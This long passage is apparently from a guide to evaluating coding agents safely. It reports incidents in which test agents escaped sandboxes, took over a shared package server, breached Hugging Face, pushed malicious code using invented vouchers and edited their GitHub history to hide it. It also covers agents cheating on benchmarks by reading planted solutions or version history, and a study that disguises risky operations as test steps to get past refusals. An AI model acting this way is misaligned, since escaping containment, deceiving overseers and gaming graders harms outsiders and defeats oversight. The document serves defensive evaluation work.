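Irregular's customers included other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considers the breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to be a single issue. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces that issue to one scenario, the one with the unlucky company name. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each incident involved a different scenario. The Record notes in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular didn't give the total number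 of incidents.

OpenAI's environment blocked direct internet access, but agents in many separate runs could install software packages from the same internal server. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that agents began leaving each other notes on this server in May, using a login that the runs shared by design. By early July, agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet again through a different, previously unknown vulnerability in the same software. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their evaluation tasks, so this was also an attempt to get around the oracle.

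AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

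Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in one run, so Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts, files and public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Fresh containers couldn't prevent this because the leftovers were on the internet.

These counts may still grow. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

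### Misconfigured and defeated boundaries

A boundary is misconfigured if it was never closed, and defeated if the agent broke through it. Irregular stressed in a statement to Semafor for *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that its case wasn't a "sandbox escape". That is right, since the boundary was misconfigured, but it doesn't make the contractor look better. A misconfigured boundary is easier to find, and a single attempted connection from inside the sandbox would have revealed this one.

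The same check could have passed at OpenAI. One of the agents that reached the internet had first tried to connect directly, and the network controls blocked it. AISI intended to limit what agents could do online but had nothing in place to enforce that limit, so its boundary was neither misconfigured nor defeated.

| Tester | Intended limit | Why it failed | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
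| Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet access | Misconfigured: the connection was open | Review of stored transcripts, about seven months late in the oldest case |
| OpenAI | No direct internet access, packages from a shared server | Defeated: agents exploited flaws in the server | Internal detection on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| AISI | Attack only the simulated network | Open by choice: no technical control enforced the limit | Alert about unusual traffic, on the fourth day |

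Each fault needs a different remedy. A tester can find connections left open by mistake by checking the configuration. Guarding against an unknown flaw requires additional, independent layers of isolation and someone monitoring the test. If the agent is given internet access on purpose, the tester has to restrict what it can do there and tell it the limits.

In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It now believes the models also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and pursued the task recklessly. A faulty environment and a badly behaved agent can contribute to the same incident, so containment has to hold even when the agent behaves badly.

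### Before each batch

The test harness should test the sandbox's isolation from the inside before every batch of trials. A short script can try to connect to an outside address that the tester controls, look up a public domain name, write outside the permitted folders and read another trial's files. Every attempt should fail. Anthropic's rules require testers to verify the configuration before each evaluation and to have the model under test look for weaknesses and try to escape. The model does this without internet access and under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. *SandboxBench*, a set of 15 ready-made challenges, could supply part of such a check. Eight of the challenges test escape from containers, three test sending data out through network filters and four test finding planted credentials.

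Names need checking too. Irregular had looked for existing companies with the name it chose, but the check missed the real domain because it was obscure. New domains also appear all the time, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run. Using a name that can't belong to anyone else is safer. Internet standards reserve the endings ".test" and ".example" for such purposes, though an agent may recognize them as fake. A domain that the tester has registered looks more natural. Names of packages and user accounts need the same care.

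Tasks should also be solvable. At all three organizations, some of the agents couldn't finish their task by the intended route, or believed they couldn't. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behavior, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Still, testers can easily check that a task is solvable by running a known correct solution first. Some tests need an impossible task, such as the reward-hacking audits' debugging jobs that had no legitimate fix, and those tests need especially tight isolation.

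Prompts should state limits as instructions. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If an agent is told it has no internet access but does, it has reason to think that everything it reaches is part of the exercise. The wording also affects what a test measures, because an agent that stays in bounds after an explicit prohibition might not do so without one. To study that difference, testers can drop the instruction and leave the technical block in place.

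### While the batch runs

A person or an automated monitor has to watch outbound traffic during the trials. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including at least one of them.

Live monitoring is difficult in cybersecurity tests because the permitted work looks like an attack. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of it. A bug-fixing trial is much easier to monitor because it should contact only the model's API and perhaps a package server. Any other connection attempt should trigger an alert.

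The monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was a simulation.

An alert only helps if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, although Axios was writing with hindsight. By contrast, AISI terminated all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its own alert.

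Testers should therefore write down the stop conditions before the batch starts, when nobody is under pressure to finish it. For an ordinary coding test, a reasonable rule is to end the trial if the agent tries to cross the boundary and stop the whole batch if it succeeds. The batch should also stop if agents in separate trials turn out to be communicating. It should restart only after someone has found and closed the path the agents used and checked for similar ones.

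### The run record

Besides what the agent read and did, the record needs details that show later which trials used a faulty configuration:

- the exact version of the container image, the virtual machine and the network rules;
- the result of the boundary probe for that batch;
- every outbound connection that the agent attempted, whether it succeeded or not;
- the credentials that the trial received, and when the tester revoked them;
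- links to any server or account that other trials could also use.

The test harness should store this record outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it. In AISI's worst case, after somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier GitHub activity to look harmless.

With such a record, a tester who learns that an image had an open connection can list the affected trials at once. Anthropic had to search for the runs with internet access, and its first search missed some. The tester needs to rerun the affected trials even if nothing bad happened in them, because an agent with internet access may have looked up the fix.

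The effects of a fault can also outlast it. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on 8 July, after the company had closed the old one. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

### When isolation makes the test less realistic

Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some tests lose their value without it. AISI enabled internet access for much the same reason. AISI now requires a justification each time and is building finer network controls into its simulated networks.

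Simulated services partly solve this problem. The test harness can give the agent local versions of a package server, an issue tracker and a few web pages that respond much like the real ones. Somebody has to build these services and keep them consistent, as the DTap team had to. A capable agent may also fail because it needs a page that nobody thought to include.

Agents can also escape the test environment through simulated and substitute services. OpenAI's package server existed partly so that agents wouldn't need to contact public registries. Giving each trial its own read-only copy of the server removes the channel between trials. The copy should have no internet connection.

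Isolation can also leave traces that reveal the test. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and identified one of its operators, despite countermeasures.

Simulation lets testers study dangerous behavior without endangering outsiders. When Anthropic recreated elements of its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of the capture-the-flag scenario, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the replication of the package incident, however, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate on real systems could be much lower, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from the result.

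For most coding tests, the conflict is milder, because fixing a bug requires little from the outside world. In the token example, the tester can install the project's packages in advance and run private copies of the issue tracker and build service inside the sandbox. These copies hold the outsider's comment and the "public" build log. If the agent prints the dummy token in that log, the oracle can find it without the token being exposed to the internet.

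## Deciding what happened in a trial

When a trial of the token example ends, the test harness has a transcript, a changed repository and a build log. The oracle has to decide from these whether the agent fixed the bug and whether the token leaked. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent applications, counts a leak only if there is evidence that protected information reached an unauthorized recipient. The agent's own statement that it disclosed something is not enough.

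### Three kinds of oracle

A state check looks at what changed in files, databases or network traffic. A trace check looks at which commands the agent ran and which tools it called. A judge model is a language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict.

Searching the build log for the dummy token is a state check. If the agent reports that it printed the token as instructed in the comment, but the build crashed before that step, the search correctly finds nothing, because the token never leaked. Chen and colleagues rely on state checks in DTap and avoid judge models, whose verdicts can be inconsistent.

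The search misses the token if the agent prints it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Anyone can decode it, but the original text never appears in the log. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* describes a check that also looks for Base64, hexadecimal, URL-encoded and reversed versions of a secret. Even a search for the encoded token can miss a leak. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so if the agent encodes `KEY=` together with the token, the token's part of the output changes. It is safer to decode everything in the log that looks like Base64 and search the result. A state check can also run too early. If the agent edits a workflow file so that the next build prints the token, the token won't appear in the log until that build runs.

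A trace check catches an agent that refuses in words but acts anyway. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it called two tools to query and export the protected data. This may be common. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' refusals in chat with their tool calls. In some cases, the models made the unsafe call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In the token example, the trace would contain the command that prints the token, whatever the agent wrote.

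But a trace check that counts this command as a leak is wrong if the command failed for a technical reason, such as a missing program. It can also miss a real leak. If the agent runs the project's own `diagnose.sh` and that script prints every environment variable, the command in the trace looks harmless.

A judge model can recognize things that are hard to write a rule for. The agent might describe the token in prose, with half in one comment and half in another, or rewrite a test so that it still runs but no longer checks anything. Judges are less reliable when an agent sounds as if it has finished the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked judge models to tell real successes from false ones, in which the agent claims success but has failed. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing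 scores 0.5. On one benchmark no judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct outcome. On another, where the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, they scored between 0.18 and 0.30, worse than guessing. They tended to take a long series of tool calls as a sign that the work was done. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

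### Attempted, executed and effective attacks

An attack is attempted if the model proposes the harmful action, executed if the agent harness carries the action out, and effective if the attacker gets the intended result.

The token appeared in the log in three of the ten trials scored earlier. Suppose the agent also tried to print it in two other trials. In one, the agent harness blocked the command, and in the other, the command ran but the build service failed to save the log. The attack was then attempted in five trials, executed in four and effective in three, so the attack success rate is 50%, 40% or 30%, depending on whether the tester counts attempted, executed or effective attacks.

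The number of attempts reflects the model's behavior, the number of executions also depends on the agent harness, and the number of effects depends on the whole setup, including luck. A tester who reports only effective attacks counts the unsaved log as a safe outcome, although a real attacker would probably succeed on the next build.

The difference can be much larger than in this example. *AgentHijack* (2026) tested visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Across 600 cases, the attacker's target text appeared in the model's output 84.5% of the time, the output was a valid action 47.0% of the time, and the attack worked from end to end 20.3% of the time. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the target text in every case but never completed the attack. *ANGLER* (2026) found a similar gap for web agents, which engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but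 completed the attacker's goal in 17.1%.

The denominator matters too. Suppose that in one of the ten trials the agent crashed before it opened the issue. The attack then succeeded in three of ten trials, or in three of the nine in which the agent met it. *MetaPI* (2026) defines both rates:

net rate = S / N

effective rate = S / (N − U)

N is the number of attacks, S the number that succeeded, and U the number that the agent is confirmed never to have reached. ("Effective" describes the denominator, not the harm.) *MetaPI* uses the net rate for its main comparison of defenses so that they all share a denominator. The effective rate is better for judging how well a model resists what it reads. With either rate, the tester should report crashes, timeouts and undelivered attacks separately.

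Agents sometimes offer to do something harmful without doing it. In Promptfoo's example, an agent promises to include the system's password file once the user says where to put the output. Promptfoo treats such an offer as a lead worth following up, and uses the word "exploit" only when the record shows that the agent took the action.

### A study in which the attacker never keeps the score

An adaptive attacker needs a verdict after each attempt. If the attacking model judges its own attempts, it may count an agent's agreement as a success. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) separated the attacker from the judge.

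The risky operations came from RedCode's 25 execution scenarios and were expressed as either code or text. GPT-4.1 disguised each operation as a step in a unit test, a regression test, a crash reproduction or a validation check. Each disguised request included a motivation, a test objective, a procedure and a criterion for passing. The target agent handled each request in a fresh container. An oracle then examined the agent's tool calls, outputs and file changes, using a check written for that operation, and labeled the attempt a rejection, a failure or a success.

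GPT-4.1 used the label to revise its request but did not help assign the label. It changed the story around the operation after a rejection and the procedure after a failure. It had up to two rounds of revision, with up to four variants in each.

| Share of operations carried out | Code, asked directly | Code, full method | Text, asked directly | Text, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 research setups | 44.36% | 73.61% | 28.02% | 53.93% |
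| Codex CLI with GPT-5.1 | 79.65% | 96.67% | 80.39% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 69.81% | 92.45% | 61.44% | 86.87% |

The 12 research setups combine three open agent frameworks (ReAct, CodeAct and OpenCodeInterpreter) with various models. Ge and colleagues describe 44.36% and 28.02% as refusal rates, but these numbers match the average success rates for direct requests in their results table. The refusal rates in that table average 33.8% for code and 52.3% for text. The gap they report between refusals and unsafe actions is therefore the increase in success that their method produced.

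Part of that increase may come from extra attempts, because each direct request got only one. When the team removed the revisions for ReAct with GPT-4o, the disguise alone cut refusals from 38.27% to 7.60%, but verified successes rose only from 60.40% to 61.07%. Nearly all the requests that the agent no longer refused failed instead, so a tester who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated the disguise's effectiveness as an attack.

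The three baselines were the published jailbreak methods MasterKey and LLM-Fuzzer, and a jailbreak prefix from RedCode. They had the same oracle and budget of attempts. They often reduced refusals, but their effect on verified successes was small, unstable or negative. Against one small model, LLM-Fuzzer almost eliminated refusals, but successes fell sharply.

The oracle can miss partial harm that doesn't meet the written check. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that some of the operations have little effect on the system. An agent has less reason to refuse those operations.

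### Evidence to keep

Promptfoo's documentation matches each risk with something to plant and something to collect. These are some of its pairings:

| Risk | What the tester prepares | Strong evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repository text steers the agent | An instruction with a canary in a README, comment or issue | The canary in an answer, a file or a tool call |
| The agent reads a secret | A dummy value in the environment | A command that reads, prints or stores it |
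| The agent writes outside the project | A file outside the project, with its hash (a fingerprint of its contents) | A changed hash |
| The agent contacts an unapproved server | A trap server that the tester controls | A request in the server's log |
| The agent leaves automation that leaks data later | The address of a trap server | A workflow or hook that sends data there |
| The agent weakens the tests | Hashes of the test files | A changed hash, or a failed check run outside the agent's workspace |

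Promptfoo starts with the checks that take the least compute. It looks for canaries, then for suspicious patterns such as `test.skip()`, and uses a judge model only if it finds neither. If the tester has configured an outside check and its report is missing, Promptfoo counts the trial as a failure, because the agent might have removed the report. It assigns lower confidence to a result based only on a judge model's reading of the final answer.

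Every trial needs its own canary, so that a token left over from an earlier trial isn't mistaken for a new leak. Canaries also limit which attacks can be used. Promptfoo automatically leaves out attack strategies that encode or rewrite the prompt, because they would garble the planted values. Attacks that the oracle can't score still need to be tested another way.

### When the tests for the legitimate task are wrong

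Utility figures depend on the tests used to decide whether the agent did its job, and OpenAI has found serious faults in two of the best-known test sets.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent reads an issue and changes the code, and hidden tests taken from the developers' fix determine whether it passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

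OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% fault rate among them can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the 500. The other 362 could contain more, especially problems whose tests let wrong solutions pass, since a sample of failures is unlikely to include many of those.

An agent can also pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the project's later release notes.

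OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

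This estimate covers the whole public set, whereas the 59.4% covers only hard problems, so comparing the two would make Pro look better than it is. The estimate also assumes the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, because only flagged tasks got the deeper review. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in unflagged tasks to check how readily the reviewers call a task broken.

The broken tasks don't mean that models' scores are 30 points too low, because some of those tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, but OpenAI considers only roughly 70% sound, so these models must be passing some of the broken ones.

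### Passing without doing the work

An agent games the grader when it passes the check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. This is reward hacking in the broader sense, which includes copying the answer as well as rigging a test.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect a real solution. It counts the pass as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific bypass and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to. If an agent writes good tests but puts them in the wrong file, and the grader accepts them, the pass is unearned, but this is a weakness in the grader and not a violation.

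ImpossibleBench (2025) makes cheating easy to identify because its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by exploiting the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and each cheated on between 78% and 100% of the tasks.

Other experiments with faulty tests found much less cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents were explicitly forbidden to cheat and could report the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, cheated in 7% of cases. In a separate comparison, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

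In their main experiment, Roth and colleagues planted an `admin/` folder in each of 89 terminal tasks. The folder contained the reference solution and the grader's tests, and file watchers recorded any access to them. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent read or used these files, under three of the five prompts.

| Agent | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to read `admin/` |
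|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, because a tester can ask for honest work but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. The numbers may undercount cheating, because the watchers monitor only the planted files. They may also overcount it, because the folder's README explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The watchers count this the same as copying the solution without telling the user.

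Agents also find answers that nobody planted. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks, and on SWE-bench Pro the most common shortcut was finding the official fix in the repository's version history. For each model, they measured the share of passed tasks in which at least one passing attempt was a violation. That share was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop after Fable 5 may not reflect better behavior, because the setups differed in whether agents could reach the history or the internet. Such passes can also distort METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of tasks an agent can complete.

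Closing the leak doesn't stop agents from looking for the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) removed the later history, blocked the network and gave agents 20 hard tasks, and nearly every model still searched for the fix. No agent could obtain it, so a state check would find nothing, but the traces contain the attempts. Some commands in the traces are hard to interpret. Gui includes listing the installed packages in the most serious category, although an honest engineer might do the same to understand a build failure.

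### Defenses against gaming

Hidden tests are the usual defense against reward hacking. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests exercise each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as reward hacking, but an agent could also produce a gap by trying honestly and failing to make the features work together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also uses hidden checks for other outputs, recomputing the result where the agent can't see it.

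The grader should also run where the agent can't access it. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) have one scorer in the workspace, which the agent can read and in some tasks edit. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the score on data the agent never sees. In the token example, the tester would copy the agent's changes into a clean container, restore the original test files, and run them with some hidden tests.

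Failures get attention anyway, but someone still has to read the transcripts of passing trials. If 5% of passes are unearned, a random sample of 60 passes has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one unearned pass. An automated scan for access to version history, outside websites or grading files can flag other suspicious transcripts. A second agent could also review the work before anyone accepts it.

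Repairs also need testing. In one case from Luo and colleagues, a patch blocked the command that had retrieved the official fix, and replaying the old transcript confirmed that the block worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Replaying an exploit tests only the route the agent took last time, so the tester also has to run new trials.

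### Validating the oracle

Before the first trial, the tester can run the oracle on cases with known answers. For the token example, these would include:

- the project's official fix, and a correct fix written in a different way, which should both pass;
- the unchanged repository, and a version without the failing test, which should both fail;
- logs containing the token in plain text, in Base64 and split across two lines, which should all count as leaks;
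- a log that quotes the outsider's comment but not the token, which shouldn't count.

The differently written fix would have exposed the `get_annotation` problem. The planted leaks matter most when a test finds no successful attacks, because a broken oracle would give the same result.

A judge model also needs to be checked against human labels. Two members of Luo's team independently labeled 39 transcripts as legitimate, unearned or a violation. They agreed on 31, and the team's automated judges matched the human label on all 31. This result is encouraging, but it excludes the eight transcripts on which the humans disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. The sample is also so small that a judge with a 9% error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all 31 right. Labelers shouldn't see the oracle's verdict before they label a trial, and their sample should include trials that the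 oracle scored as safe, so that they can find leaks it missed.

*Agentic Security* (2026) shows why the error rates belong in the report. Its test harness announced many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the scorer had simply matched the text. The share of reported successes that are real is

precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

where π is the true attack success rate, η the chance that the oracle detects a real success, and φ the chance that it raises a false alarm. *Agentic Security* puts typical text-matching scorers at about η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3. If 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a scorer reports 45 of them along with 285 false alarms. The measured rate is 33% instead of 5%, and only 14% of the reported successes are real.

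A tester who knows the oracle's detection rate η and false-alarm rate φ can recover the true success rate π from the measured rate r, because π = (r − φ) / (η − φ). Here, (0.33 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) gives the true 5%. When successful attacks are rare, though, a small error in φ can change the result substantially. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.28, the result would be about 8%. When the oracle reports few successes, reading every one takes less work and is more reliable than correcting the total.

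A complete result for the ten trials of the token example would show that the agent attempted the leak five times, executed it four times and leaked the token three times, and that in one trial it never reached the comment. It would also include how many planted leaks the oracle caught and how many clean logs it wrongly flagged.

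## Why one run is not enough: consistency over repeated trials

In the ten trials of the token example, the agent fixed the bug eight times and leaked the token three times. A tester who ran only one trial would have had a 60% chance of seeing a fix without a leak, and might well have approved the agent. The next trial could have put the token in a public log, even though nothing about the model, the agent harness or the task had changed.

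### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its output one word fragment at a time. It normally picks each fragment at random, with more likely fragments picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely fragment and produce the same output every time.

Even when a model is set to always pick the most likely next fragment of text, its output can vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. When two fragments are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks.

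Tools also add variation. A test suite may time out on a busy machine, or parallel tool calls may finish in a different order. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that they run regularly on their own coding agent. One run exposed a fault in which parallel tool calls interfered with each other and crashed the agent.

Small differences grow because the model reads everything it has already written before it continues. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon trials diverge. They ran six combinations of model and agent harness on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each model's usual temperature and ten times at 0, for a total of 60,000 trials. Two DeepSWE-preview trials of the same task typically diverged at the fifth fragment at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature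 0, which is still very early in a session.

In one pair of trials at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 fragments were identical. Then the agent planned to search for the class in one trial and to check the source code in the other. In the first trial, it searched a single file and later inserted the method where it broke the syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. This pair shows how quickly two trials can diverge, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure, since the first trial might have succeeded if the agent had continued again from the same point.

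These differences also affect the total score. Across ten runs, each attempting all 500 tasks once, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and many claimed improvements are no larger than that.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any configuration, and it lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved in a minimal agent harness from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore test a weaker agent than the one developers use, and the results will still vary from run to run.

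Both agent harnesses in this study kept the whole conversation in the model's context. Products such as Codex shorten the conversation when it grows too long, which could add variation that Bjarnason and colleagues didn't measure.

### Three ways to summarize repeated trials

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the trials are independent. Three measures answer different questions about it:

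- pass@1 = p is the chance that one trial succeeds.
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds.
- pass^k = p^k is the chance that all k trials succeed.

pass@k is useful when someone can try several times and pick out a good result. It assumes that a reliable check exists, because a developer who can't recognize the correct fix among five gains little from having it. pass^k suits work that nobody reviews, where every failure counts.

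The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate these values from c successes in n trials. For pass@1, the estimate is c/n. For the other two, the standard estimators count groups of trials:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. Neither formula works for k larger than n.

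The agent in the token example fixed the bug in eight of ten trials. To estimate pass^8, the tester counts the possible groups of eight among the ten trials. There are 45, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%.

A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.8^8 = 16.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this is equivalent to drawing trials with replacement, so the same success can count several times, as though the agent had repeated it. The counting formula uses each trial at most once per group.

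The two methods also behave differently when the whole experiment is repeated. If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and sets of ten trials would give these estimates:

| Successes in ten trials | How often this happens | Counting formula | Eighth power of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
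| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| **Average estimate** | | **16.8%** | **28.7%** |

The counting formula is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average. The simpler method overestimates on average, because a lucky set of nine or ten successes raises the estimate more than an unlucky set lowers it.

For a single task, though, 2.2% isn't a better guess than 16.8%. The method that gives 2.2% is right on average, which helps when the tester averages over many tasks, because the errors then tend to cancel. On one task, both estimates have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Eight successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true success rate, and so 0.2% to 82% for pass^8.

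The imprecision comes from estimating the chance of eight consecutive successes from only ten trials. For pass^2, the counting formula gives 28/45, or 62%, and the simpler method gives 64%, so the choice of method hardly matters. A tester who wants to report pass^8 needs many more than ten trials per task, or a large number of tasks.

### The same average, very different agents

An agent can average 80% on two test suites in different ways. On the first, it succeeds at each task 80% of the time. On the second, it always succeeds at four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. Its pass^5, the chance of succeeding at a task in all five trials, averaged over tasks, is 0.8^5, or 33%, on the first suite and 80% on the second. Developers can use the agent safely on the second suite's tasks once they know which ones to exclude, but they can't safely leave it unattended on any task in the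 first.

Real agents fall between these extremes. The AgentLens benchmark has 16 Java scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 test points. Podivilov and colleagues ran an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 through all of them five times. It passed 15 points every time and failed one every time. The other 16 were flaky, meaning the agent passed some runs and failed others.

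The benchmark's overall quality index hardly showed this. Its standard deviation over the five runs was 0.94 on a scale of 100, partly because passing the formal checks is only one of its six components and partly because lucky and unlucky results on different points cancel out.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found a similar pattern on harder tasks. They built a set of checks for whether to believe a recorded benchmark score, one of which repeats each task five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all five repeats on 87 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time.

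The table shows these results alongside those for the two imaginary suites and for two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent and tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Imaginary: four fifths always succeed, the rest never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
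| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |

GLM-5.1 has a higher pass@1 than Devstral-2 but a lower pass^5. The two models were tested on different tasks, so this doesn't rank them, but a higher average doesn't guarantee more dependable work. The introduction to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* understates the widest gap between best and worst case as 24.9 points. That figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, while DeepSWE-preview's gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

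A tester has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the suite's average pass rate to the fifth power treats all tasks as equally hard. For GLM-5.1, this would give 20% instead of 46.9%.

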